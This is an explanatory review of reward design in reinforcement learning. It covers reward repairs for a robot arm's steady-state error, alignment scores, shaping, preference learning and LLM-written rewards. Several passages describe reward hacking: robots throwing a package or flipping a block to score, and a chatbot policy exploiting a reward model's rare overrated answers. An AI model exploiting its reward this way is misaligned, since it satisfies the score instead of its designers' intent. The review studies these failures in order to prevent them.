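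The study covers only one small task, but it suggests some easy precautions. A designer can try the final reward with a second algorithm and another discount factor, and can add up the reward for a whole run by hand. Engel and Babuška compared their three reward formulas using only one learning algorithm, so the arm's improved reward, which uses the absolute value, might have suited only that algorithm. Wang and colleagues got the same ranking with a different algorithm, which makes this less likely.

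### A score for agreement with people

A single pair of behaviours can expose a fault, but a designer who has to choose between several formulas needs some kind of grade. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*. A trajectory is the record of one run. A person ranks several trajectories, a program ranks the same ones by return, and the coefficient compares the two rankings pair by pair:

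$$\sigma = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and $Q$ is the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the ranking by return, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Nobody has to write down the true reward to calculate it. The coefficient tests the discount factor as well as the reward function.

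The table applies it to four movements of the arm, with penalties calculated for a discount factor of 0.97 and no time limit.

| Movement | Rank by eye | Quadratic penalty | Absolute-value penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops on the target after 0.2 s | 1 | 113.6 | 40.1 |
| Stops on the target after 0.4 s | 2 | 110.5 | 70.3 |
| Stops 8.1 degrees short after 0.2 s | 3 | 105.9 | 60.0 |
| Hangs still | 4 | 411 | 262 |

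Four movements make six pairs. The quadratic reward orders the three pairs that include the hanging arm correctly and the other three incorrectly, so its coefficient is (3 − 3)/6 = 0. The absolute-value reward gets only one pair wrong, the slow accurate movement and the fast inaccurate one, so its coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. On this small sample, the formula with the higher coefficient is the one that worked better in the experiment, and calculating the coefficients requires no training.

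The coefficient gives every pair the same weight, however serious the mistake. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate this with a car whose return is 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. They add a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of a safe trip and a 10 per cent chance of a crash, so its expected return is 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would not. All the other pairs are in the right order, so the coefficient is again 0.67. The arm's reward gets the same score for a debatable choice between speed and accuracy, which is much less serious than accepting a crash on one trip in ten.

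Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly had to choose the better of two reward functions for Hungry Thirsty. They chose correctly 65 per cent of the time when they saw only the functions and 93 per cent when they also saw the coefficients. They also found the work less demanding with the coefficients. The participants were given the ranking of 12 trajectories, so the study did not measure the effort of ranking them.

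In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, in which eleven practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time if the designer had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent if not. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, because the groups had only six and five members and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. Seeing the coefficient also saved little work. Participants who saw it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

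### Distances between reward functions

Another approach compares two reward functions directly. EPIC (Gleave and colleagues, 2021) is a distance that first removes differences that cannot change which policy is best, such as scale, and then measures how closely the two rewards correlate. STARC (Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is a family of similar distances with a stronger guarantee. When a learner moves to a policy with an equal or higher proxy return, the maximum loss in true return is proportional to the distance between the two rewards. A distance of zero therefore rules out reward hacking. A small distance limits the loss, but the limit also depends on the environment and may be too loose to be useful.

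To find a mismatch with these distances, a designer needs the true reward as one of the two functions, which is why Muslimani and colleagues did not use them. Engel and Babuška had a specification for their arm but no true reward, and if they had been able to write one, they could have considered training on it. The distances are more useful to researchers who test methods on problems where the true reward is known, or who want to measure how much a reward changed between drafts. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses EPIC to compare drafts, in support of its finding that language models mostly adjust the weights when they revise a reward.

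### Behaviour that nobody listed

The four movements in the arm's table do not include the kind that scores best under the quadratic reward, in which the arm slows down in proportion to the remaining distance and the penalty is only about 75. A designer who had not thought of this movement might conclude from the table that the reward's best policy stops short of the target. Any ranking covers only behaviour that someone has imagined or an earlier policy has produced, and hardly anyone would have thought to include a robot that turns a Lego block upside down.

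Muslimani and colleagues recommend collecting trajectories from partly trained agents with different rewards, so that the set includes some behaviour the designer did not choose. The set can be fairly small. In Hungry Thirsty, coefficients from 12 trajectories had a correlation of 0.83 with those from 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised the correlation to 0.93. A task with more ways to go wrong would presumably need more trajectories.

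The sanity checks have a similar weakness. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, but it notes that some of the checks are impractical by hand because nobody can go through every traffic situation to see whether a reward encourages something undesirable. As a first step, the review suggests using programs that search for critical situations automatically.

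Designers also have to watch what a trained policy does. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package gently to a target. Some policies threw it there instead, and these counted as successes because the package arrived. The throwing was obvious on video but did not show up in the reward statistics.

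A designer can also miss problems when watching video. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers watched recordings of trained robots and rated how well each had completed its task. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.78 with the benchmark's score on simple robot-arm tasks, such as pressing a button, but only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks. One robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. Force is hard to see in a recording, and some of the camera angles hid the important part of the task.

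Two raters are too few for precise figures, but the 2014 arm has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Its error left the weight about 6 millimetres from the target position, which an observer could easily overlook but a log of the angle would show immediately. An observer could easily have seen the Lego robot's failure, but a log of the height of the block's bottom face would have looked like success.

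## How can the reward be changed so that the learner settles on the target?

An engineer who finds a steady-state error in an ordinary controller usually adds an *integral term*, a running sum of past errors that makes a PI controller keep adjusting its output until the error is gone. Wang and colleagues applied this idea to the reward function. With a quadratic reward, their simulated car had kept a gap 27 centimetres off target. An absolute-value reward had nearly removed the error but made the ride jerky.

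### Penalising the accumulated error

Wang and colleagues kept the quadratic reward and subtracted a further penalty at each step:

$$w\left(\frac{c_t}{c_{\max}}\right)^2$$

Here $c_t$ is the accumulated error, $c_{\max}$ is a scaling constant of 60 metres and $w$ is a weight. When they added up the error from the start of the run, training became very slow and sometimes struggled to converge. The car starts 5 metres from the right gap, so it collects a large sum before it can possibly get there, and a sum of absolute errors never falls again. They therefore tried two sums that count mainly late errors:

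$$c_t^{(1)} = \sum_{i=125}^{t}|e_i|, \qquad c_t^{(2)} = \sum_{i=0}^{t}\frac{|e_i|}{1+0.1\,e^{T/2-i}}$$

The first sum ignores the first 125 of the run's 600 steps, so the designer must know roughly when the car settles. The second sum is meant for designers who don't know this. It gives each error a weight that rises during the run of length $T$. If $i$ and $T$ count steps, the weight jumps from almost zero at step 290 to 0.9 at step 300, so in practice the second sum also has a threshold, halfway through the run.

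The extra penalty changes the incentive enormously. Under the quadratic reward, an error of 27 centimetres throughout the run adds 0.065 to the total penalty. With the first sum and its weight of 0.1, the same error adds about 73 more, when the best possible total under the quadratic reward alone is about 9. (Both figures leave out discounting.)

| Reward | Error in the gap | Error after a lane change |
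|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 27 cm | 2.3 cm |
| Quadratic, plus errors after a fixed step | 7.3 mm | 0.18 mm |
| Quadratic, plus errors with a rising weight | 9.2 mm | 0.49 mm |
| Absolute value | 2.9 mm | 0.055 mm |

The absolute-value reward was the most accurate in both tasks, but it produced spikes in the rate at which the car changed its acceleration or turned its wheels. This is because an absolute-value penalty is the same for one jolt of size 10 as for ten jolts of size 1, while a quadratic penalty is ten times as large for the single jolt. A passenger would never notice the difference between 3 and 7 millimetres but might well notice the jolts, so the integral term is the better choice for a car. Wang and colleagues give one error figure per reward and no measure of spread, so the smaller differences in the table may not be reliable. They also did not try combining an absolute-value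 penalty on the gap with a quadratic one on the jolts.

The penalty on accumulated error also can't be predicted from the learner's state, which contains the gap error, the speed difference and the acceleration, but not the accumulated error or the time. The same state can therefore bring a small penalty early in the run and a large one later, and the critic can only learn some average of the two. Adding the accumulated error to the state would solve this.

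### Putting the memory in the controller

Weber and colleagues put the running sum in the controller. Their policy has two outputs for each control signal, and the signal sent to the machine is

$$u_k = u_k^{P} + T_I\sum_{i=0}^{k}u_i^{I}$$

where $u^P$ acts at once, $u^I$ accumulates and $T_I$ sets how fast it does so. An ordinary policy has no memory, so it applies the same voltage every time the arm is in the same state. If that voltage just balances gravity at 8 degrees below the target, the arm stays there. With the accumulating output, the arm can rest only where $u^I$ is zero, because any other value keeps changing the voltage. The policy no longer has to know the exact holding voltage, but it does have to learn to make $u^I$ zero at the target and not slightly to one side of it.

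This helps explain why Weber and colleagues hold that reward design alone cannot solve the problem, since a better reward does not make an approximate policy exact. The case is strongest when the load can change. If the 2014 arm's weight becomes 10 per cent heavier after training, holding it level takes about 0.4 volts more, and a policy that adds 10 volts per radian of sag leaves the arm about 2.3 degrees too low. No choice of reward would have given the policy information about the new weight, whereas a working integrator keeps adding voltage until the arm is level.

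The table shows the average score after the transients had died down, where zero would be perfect.

| System | Best ordinary learner | Best learner with integrator | PI controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | −0.0528 | −0.0273 | −0.0276 |
| Motor | −0.1236 | −0.0473 | −0.0002 |

Weber and colleagues report an improvement of up to 52 per cent, and of more than 38 per cent for the motor. The improvement calculated from their scores is 48 per cent for the power supply and 62 per cent for the motor, so they seem to have reported the share of the penalty that remained. Because the score uses the square root of the error, the motor's error fell proportionally more than the penalty. If the error was steady, it fell from about 1.5 to about 0.2 per cent of the current limit. The PI controller was still far more accurate on the motor, though the learner with the integrator did better in the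 three examples where the target changed.

The integrator slowed training and made results vary more across the 550 learners, and a few results were very poor. On the motor, the median learner with an integrator did slightly worse than the median learner without one, so the benefit depends on training many controllers and keeping the best. The method also needed a penalty on both outputs, gradually reduced to zero during training, to encourage the policy to use the integrator for holding and the direct output for transients.

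A designer can also give the policy the accumulated error as an observation. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023) did this for a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. The researchers reshaped the reward to improve accuracy in general and added the accumulated error to the observations specifically to reduce the steady-state error.

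### Removing the speed penalty

The 2014 arm's speed penalty favored the slow, inaccurate movement, which had a total penalty of 105.9, compared with 113.6 for the fast, accurate one. If the penalty depends only on the angle, with the same discount factor of 0.97, the totals are about 44 for the inaccurate movement and 39 for the accurate one, so the accurate movement is better.

Engel and Babuška had warned that learning becomes too slow without a speed penalty. Zhang, Wang and Gao tested this in *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) on seven simulated machines, including a robot arm with seven joints, a quadcopter and a humanoid. With a reward that depended only on position, between 87 and 100 per cent of runs reached the target and slowed down there. A learner can learn to brake without a speed penalty because an arm that arrives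 too fast overshoots and loses position reward in the following steps. The critic therefore learns that high speed near the target leads to a lower return, even though the reward does not include speed.

The table gives the average longest time that three of the machines stayed on target.

| Machine | Position-only reward | Largest speed penalty tested | Position-only reward, policy cannot observe speed |
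|---|---|---|---|
| Double pendulum on a cart | 8.88 s | 0 s | 0.02 s |
| Seven-joint arm | 14.86 s | 1.46 s | 11.54 s |
| Humanoid | 6.74 s | 0.09 s | 5.28 s |

The last column shows that the policy often needs to observe speed even when the reward doesn't depend on it. Without speed information, the double pendulum still reached the upright position in almost every run but swung through it. The arm and the humanoid did better, probably because the arm's built-in joint control and the humanoid's contact with the ground already slow them down.

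A large speed penalty harms training partly because rare, very fast movements produce enormous penalties that distort the critic's estimates. Zhang and colleagues limited the penalty for any one step by capping the squared speed at 4. In one training run with a heavy speed weight, this raised the seven-joint arm's time on target from 0.008 to 9.46 seconds.

A small speed penalty is useful in one case. The arm has more joints than it needs to place its hand, so if the reward specifies only the hand's position and orientation, the elbow can keep drifting while the hand stays still. With that reward, the joints were slow enough only 8.8 per cent of the time. A penalty weight of 0.001 raised this to 77.5 per cent, and specifying the position of every joint worked about as well.

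These results weaken the case for the speed penalty in the 2014 reward, but they aren't conclusive. Zhang and colleagues trained with PPO in a parallel simulator, while the 2014 learner had less than seven minutes of arm time. They also measured time within a tolerance, which doesn't show how much error remained. Even without the speed penalty, the quadratic penalty is nearly flat close to the target, so closing the last few degrees would still bring little reward.

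### Paying only for time

A more drastic change is to remove the penalties on angle and speed and give the learner −1 at every step until the arm stops on the target, which ends the trial. The fastest accurate movement then has the highest return. An arm that rests anywhere else keeps receiving −1 at each step, and the reward has no weights that the designer could set badly. Finishing still has a higher return than never finishing when rewards are discounted. At a discount factor of 0.97, an arm that finishes in ten steps has a return of −8.8, and one that never finishes has a return of −33.3.

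Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, compared this *minimum-time* reward with two others on a simulated two-joint arm. The distance-based reward was +1 inside the target and minus the distance to the target elsewhere. The contact reward was +1 inside the target and 0 elsewhere. They trained 30 learners with each reward on an easy task (large target) and a hard one (small target), then tested every policy on 500 runs of 5,000 steps each.

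| Reward | Steps to target, easy | Steps to target, hard | Steps on target, easy | Steps on target, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum-time | 18.5 | 43.0 | 4,492 | 4,289 |
| Distance-based | 56.9 | 70.2 | 4,174 | 4,007 |
| Contact | 49.6 | 72.4 | 4,033 | 3,825 |

The minimum-time learners stayed on target longest, although their training trials ended as soon as they arrived, so they never practised staying. This is probably because a trial ended only if the arm was almost motionless, so they had to learn to brake. Learners trained with the other two rewards had trouble braking.

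The distance-based reward doesn't seem to have had the wrong optimum. On the hard task, the minimum-time policies earned more of this reward than the policies trained on it, so the learners trained on it had missed a better policy. The incentive to hurry was weak, at least by total score, because arriving 38 steps late loses only about 4 per cent of the reward available in a 1,000-step training trial.

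Learning is slower and more variable with this reward, because every step brings the same −1 until the learner happens to stop on the target. Vasan and colleagues found that the number of times an untrained, randomly moving policy reaches the target predicts whether learning will succeed. As a rule of thumb, they suggest at least 10 hits in 20,000 steps. The designer can change the number of hits by choosing how long the robot may try before it returns to a new starting position. In a task of catching a ball in a cup, the random policy succeeded about 47 times in 20,000 steps with a limit of 10 steps per attempt, and less than once on average with a limit of 5,000. A timeout does not end the trial, and resetting adds to the penalty, so the learner gains nothing by giving up.

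Vasan and colleagues used 20,000 steps, the length of the whole 2014 experiment, just to count the random hits. They then trained for 500,000 steps in simulation. Training on four real robots that had to find a target by camera took 60,000 to 160,000 steps, or 1.1 to 4.4 hours of movement, and succeeded on all four. They compared rewards on two real arms, where the minimum-time policies were only marginally faster than the distance-based ones, a much smaller advantage than in simulation.

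The designer still has to choose how large the target is and how slow counts as stopped. The reward doesn't encourage the arm to get closer than the edge of the target or to move gently. For the 2014 arm, the fastest movement would probably use the full 10 volts to accelerate and then to brake.

### A return that certifies the movement

A designer can also build the reward so that the return shows whether a movement is acceptable. *Guaranteeing Control Requirements via Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (De Lellis, Coraggio and colleagues, 2023) starts with a goal region, such as all positions within half a degree of the target. The system must enter the region within $k_s$ steps and stay there until step $k_p$ has passed. The method takes any bounded reward and adds a bonus $r_{in}$ for every step inside the region and a large penalty $r_{exit}$ for leaving it. It sets these numbers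 so that any movement with a return above a threshold $\sigma$ meets both requirements.

The proof considers the three ways to fail. A movement can miss the region altogether, enter it too late or leave it too early, and in each case the return is at most $\sigma$. When the original reward is zero, the condition on the bonus is

$$\sigma(1-\gamma) < r_{in} \le \frac{\sigma(1-\gamma)}{\gamma^{k_s}}$$

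The limits on the bonus ensure that a movement scores above the threshold $\sigma$ if it stays in the region throughout, but not if it arrives late. Suppose the 2014 arm has to arrive within half a second, or 25 steps, with a discount factor of 0.97 and $\sigma$ set to 100. The largest permitted bonus is then 6.42. An arm that enters at step 10 and stays has a return of 163, and one that enters at step 25 has 103. Entering at step 26 gives a return of exactly 100, which fails, and an arm that rests 8 degrees short scores 0. The same discounting that had kept the penalty for a lasting error small now lowers the return for arriving late.

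The test is conclusive only when a movement passes. The condition also allows a bonus of 4, but the arm would then have to arrive by step 10 to pass, so many acceptable movements would fail.

The exit penalty is harder to use. Discounting shrinks it too, so it has to be huge to matter late in the run. To keep the arm in the region for 100 steps, the penalty must be at least 2,320, or about 360 times the bonus. In their first test, in which a motor swings a pendulum upright, De Lellis and colleagues required 1,000 steps, which raised the penalty to 35 billion. All five learners met the requirements, but their returns fell during training because, as they got better at reaching the region, random exploratory actions pushed them out of it more often. A designer who watched only the learning curve would have thought that training was failing.

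In the second test, a simulated spacecraft had to land on a pad, and all five learners again succeeded. Training trials ended when the spacecraft landed, so the exit penalty never applied and the returns rose above the threshold as expected.

Neither test shows that the method gives high precision in practice. The pendulum's goal region allowed a motionless pendulum to lean by 24 degrees, three times the 2014 arm's average error. The theory permits a region of any size, but a smaller one is harder to find by trial and error, and the designer may ask for something the machine cannot do. The proof also assumes that the machine responds without randomness. The method is more useful before training, because the designer knows that if any policy can beat the threshold, the best policy meets the specification. After training, anyone who can run the policy to measure its return can also log the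 angle.

*A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and adds a layer around a learned policy. This layer guarantees that the system reaches a goal region, which may be a neighbourhood of the state with the highest reward. The basic guarantee doesn't limit how long this takes, though the paper also studies how quickly the system gets there.

### Guidance that leaves the best policy unchanged

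Several of these repairs make learning harder because they remove guidance. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed how to add guidance without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a *potential* $\Phi(s)$, a number for each state that is higher where the learner is closer to success, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

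$$R' = R + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the old state and $s'$ the new one. Over three steps, the added terms sum to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)] = \gamma^3\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The shaping terms form a *telescoping* sum, in which the intermediate potentials cancel. As *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out, the return has changed by $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$ after $T$ steps. In an endless run, the first term shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on the starting state, so the shaping changes the return of every policy from that state by the same amount.

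The circling bicycle would have gained nothing by circling if its shaping rewards had been differences of potentials, because a step towards the goal raises the potential and a step back lowers it again. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps in a circle can still bring positive shaping rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping. If trials end after a fixed number of steps, the designer also has to remove the final state's potential from the total, for example by setting it to zero. Ng, Harada and Russell traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards that were not differences of potentials. They also proved that any other kind of shaping reward can change the best policy in some environment.

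The 2014 speed penalty is not a difference of potentials, because it penalizes speed at every step and gives no reward when the arm slows down. In the fast, accurate movement, speed accounts for about 74 of the total penalty of 113.6. A difference of potentials with $\Phi = -0.1\omega^2$ would penalize the arm for speeding up and reward it for braking. Because the arm starts at rest, where this potential is zero, these penalties and rewards would add up to zero for every policy in an endless run. Engel and Babuška did not try this, and it is not known whether it would have helped training as much as the ordinary penalty.

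The same cancellation means that shaping cannot repair a reward whose best policy is wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that shaping preserves the order of all policies. Suppose a designer adds a potential of −20 times the angle error to the 2014 reward to draw the arm to its target. The starting potential is −31.4, so every total penalty falls by 31.4. The accurate arm's penalty becomes 82.2 and the inaccurate arm's 74.5, so the inaccurate arm's is still lower by 7.7. The inaccurate arm misses the shaping reward for closing the last 8 degrees, but it then receives 0.085 at every step for standing still, because discounting makes the next step's potential slightly less negative than the current one. Over an endless run, the discounted sum of these small rewards equals the reward it missed.

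Shaping can still change what a learner finds in limited time. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as starting with a different guess of the returns, so a good potential acts as a good first guess. Shaping would suit the minimum-time reward, where the learner otherwise has to find the target by chance, but Vasan and colleagues did not test the combination.

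### Matching the repair to the fault

| Fault | Suitable repair | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy reaches the target, but the last part hardly pays | Absolute-value penalty, or accumulated error in the reward | Jolts, or a guess at the settling time |
| The policy cannot hold the target exactly, or the load changes | Integrator in the controller | Less reliable training |
| A speed penalty makes the best movement too slow | Remove it, cap it or turn it into a potential | Possibly slower learning |
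| The best policy misses the target | Minimum-time reward or certified threshold; a higher discount factor if discounting is the cause | Little guidance, or slower learning |
| The learner rarely finds the reward | Potential-based shaping | The designer has to supply the potential |

The first and third rows are the natural place to start for the 2014 arm, because the best policy under its reward was accurate but slow, and moving the last few degrees earned little reward. An integrator would be worth adding if the weight could change. Raising the discount factor alone would be a poor choice, because it would leave the speed penalty in place and could slow learning.

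All of these repairs depend on the designer describing the target correctly. If the Lego robot's goal region were defined as "bottom face of the red block at the height of the blue one", the robot could achieve a return above the threshold with the red block lying upside down.

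## Can people or language models supply a better reward?

All the repairs so far start from a formula that a designer wrote by hand, so they leave out whatever the designer forgot. A robot could instead treat the formula as evidence of what the designer wanted, and act cautiously in situations where the formula provides no such evidence.

### The written reward as a clue

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this idea with a robot that crosses a grid of dirt and grass to reach a target. Its designer, Alice, writes a reward that favours short routes, and dirt over grass. She pictures a map of 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, where the reward works well. The robot then moves to a map where 5 per cent of the cells are lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her reward doesn't penalise it, and a robot that follows the reward literally drives straight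 through the lava.

A robot that uses inverse reward design begins with many candidates for the reward Alice really had in mind, each a list of weights $w$ for the types of terrain. It works out how it would behave on the training map under her written weights $\tilde w$, and counts how many cells of each type it would cross. With $\tilde\phi$ for these counts, the probability of each candidate is

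$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(\beta\, w^T\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the candidate's probability before the robot saw the formula, and $\beta$ is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every formula she could have written. A candidate therefore becomes likely if Alice's formula produces behaviour that scores well under that candidate, compared with the behaviour the other formulas would have produced.

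A candidate that values grass highly becomes unlikely, because a designer who valued grass would not have written a formula that avoids it. But the training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever formula Alice writes. Candidates that differ only in their lava weight therefore stay as likely as before.

The robot still has to decide what to do about lava. Suppose lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, and going around it loses half a point. The average value of lava is zero, so a robot that plans by averages drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst sampled candidate reward, so it takes the detour. In their simulations, this method reliably avoided lava when the robot had a sensor for each terrain. The method also worked when the robot had no lava sensor and only 50 raw measurements per cell, though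 much less well when Alice based her formula on a classifier that recognized only the three familiar terrain types.

The same caution would keep the robot away from something unfamiliar but valuable, such as a pot of gold. The method also needs a set of candidate rewards that includes one close to the intended one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums of features, but *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows any set of rewards for which the robot can approximate the probabilities.

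Inverse reward design would not have helped the 2014 robot arm. The method assumes that the written reward works well in the setting the designer had in mind, but the arm performed badly in that setting, with its usual starting position and target. The best movement under the arm's reward is slow, so the method would have treated slowness as evidence of what Engel and Babuška wanted.

### Asking people which movement is better

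Another approach is to learn the reward from people's judgements of behaviour. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watches pairs of short *segments* of the learner's behaviour and picks the better one in each pair. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the method as a loop. The current policy, which is random at first, produces segments. A person compares some of them, a program fits a reward to the answers, and ordinary reinforcement learning improves the policy under that reward.

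The fitting step usually relies on the *Bradley–Terry model*, which turns the total learned reward $\hat r$ of two segments into the probability that a person prefers $A$ to $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{\hat r(A)}}{e^{\hat r(A)}+e^{\hat r(B)}}$$

The program adjusts the reward until these probabilities match the answers as closely as possible. A person can also call two segments equal, which counts as half a vote for each, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (2023). Each answer compares whole segments, so it contains little information about any single step. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) explains that, to make better use of people's time, the 2017 method fits several reward models and has people compare the pairs for which the models' predictions differ most.

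Most people would probably notice the arm's error of 8 degrees if they saw the sagging arm beside a level one, even though the weight was only 6 millimetres too low. This is a guess, and people may well do worse with a 4-centimetre arm on a small screen. The arm comes to rest after about a fifth of a second in a two-second trial, so most segments would show the resting position.

If people did notice the error, the learned reward would penalize it much more strongly than the quadratic reward does. Suppose they prefer the accurate arm to the sagging one 99 per cent of the time, and the sagging arm to one that hangs still 99 per cent of the time. The model fits both results with a reward difference of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99. The last 8 degrees then bring as much reward as all the degrees before them, because the difference depends on how consistently people choose, not on how many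 degrees separate the arms.

Comparisons stop helping when people can no longer see a difference. Errors of 1 and 2 degrees put the weight about 0.7 and 1.5 millimetres too low. If people call those two movements equal, the fitted reward will be the same for both, so training won't favour the more accurate one. The method also needs an accurate movement for comparison, and early in training there may not be one. So comparisons would probably have reduced the 8-degree error to one or two degrees. A designer who needs accuracy to half a degree would have to show people the logged angle, and could instead put that angle directly in the reward formula.

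The program also has to observe whatever people care about. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations*, give the example of a robot carrying a coffee mug. If its description of the task leaves out the mug's orientation, the reward cannot include people's preference for an upright mug, and the program may attribute their choices to something else. For the robot arm, observing its angle and speed is enough.

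### Accurate on the data, wrong for the policy

A learned reward can fit its data almost perfectly and still produce a bad policy. Suppose a chatbot's reward model scores 9,999 of every 10,000 answers in its data exactly right, and the remaining answers, all of one kind, 10 points too high. Its average error is a thousandth of a point. But because training favors high scores, the chatbot may learn to give only that kind of answer, which earns 10 undeserved points every time.

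If a behaviour makes up a fraction $p$ of the data, an average error of $\epsilon$ allows an error as large as $\epsilon/p$ on that behaviour. A low enough average error guarantees a good policy if the data include everything the policy could do, but how low it must be depends on the rarest behaviour that could ruin the result. For a program that writes text, almost every possible answer is so rare that no achievable error would be low enough. Testing the model on fresh data of the same kind doesn't reveal the problem, because the dangerous behaviour is just as rare there.

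*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term *reward-model generalization gap* for the drop in a reward model's accuracy between its training data and the optimised policy's output. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers tend to be better, which can be true in its training data but false for the very long answers that the policy then learns to produce.

Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original policy, based on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the probabilities have shifted, but this doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting policy as an exponential tilting of the original one, so each answer's probability grows exponentially with its reward. With a penalty of one point per unit of divergence, an advantage of 10 points multiplies the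 odds of an answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, which raises the overrated answer from 0.01 per cent of the output to 69 per cent.

Repeated comparisons would help by supplying more data from the current policy. When new answers from people are too expensive, the program can reuse the old ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) refits the reward model during training and gives more weight to old examples that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results in summarising and chatting. The method requires knowing how likely the original policy was to write each example, and reweighting can't supply examples missing from the data.

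### Letting a language model write the formula

A language model can also write the reward as program code, which a designer can read and correct. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a description of each task and the simulator's source code. GPT-4 wrote 16 reward functions, and a program trained a policy with each. GPT-4 then revised the best one after reading how the values of its terms had changed during training. The process ran for five rounds and was repeated five times from scratch, producing 400 reward functions per task.

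Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and report that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83 per cent of the tasks. This figure seems to include ties, since they also report that Eureka matched or beat the experts on all 9 tasks in one group and 15 of 20 in the other, a total of 24 of 29. The result is still impressive, because the training settings had been tuned for the expert rewards. Many of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the expert rewards, and a few correlated negatively but worked much better than the expert ones.

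Eureka selects rewards with a *fitness function* that scores the trained policy, so someone still has to define success. This would have been easy for the arm, since a program can measure both speed and steady-state error. Searching 400 formulas at 400 seconds of arm time each would take about 44 hours, which is a lot for a real arm but very little in simulation. The search would presumably have found a better reward than the quadratic one, but it is still trial and error and could fit the formula to the quirks of one learning algorithm, as human designers do.

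Selecting rewards by task success can also produce behavior that people like less. In one experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid run and told GPT-4 what to change. The resulting runner was slower than the one with the best fitness score, but a large majority of 20 viewers preferred the slower one.

### The package that should have been pushed

Reward Design Agent, Lee and colleagues' system, replaces the person in that experiment with a model that can process images. In the thrown-package example, they had told the humanoid to walk to the package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The humanoid threw the package when trained with Eureka's reward. With the benchmark's own reward, written by people, it apparently kicked the package, although Lee and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that it reached the package but failed to deliver it.

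The agent uses GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025. GPT-5 splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards with a term for each subtask. After training, it uses images from the trial and the reward's terms to score each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1 and describe what went wrong. It then rewrites the least satisfactory subtask and revises the reward.

In the package task, an early policy leaned its torso against the box and shoved it forward. GPT-5 identified the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for forward motion by the contact score of whichever hand was touching less firmly. Pushing the box with the torso or one hand then earned almost no reward for forward motion. The policy was already delivering the package every time when its *alignment* score, which rates how well the behaviour follows the instruction, was only 0.30. By the end of the search, alignment had risen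 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the human-written reward.

The table gives the averages for 12 tabletop tasks from ManiSkill and 4 humanoid tasks from HumanoidBench. Lee and colleagues gave Eureka the same language model and computing budget.

| Reward | Tabletop: alignment | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: alignment | Humanoid: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
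| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | slightly above 0.42 |
| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

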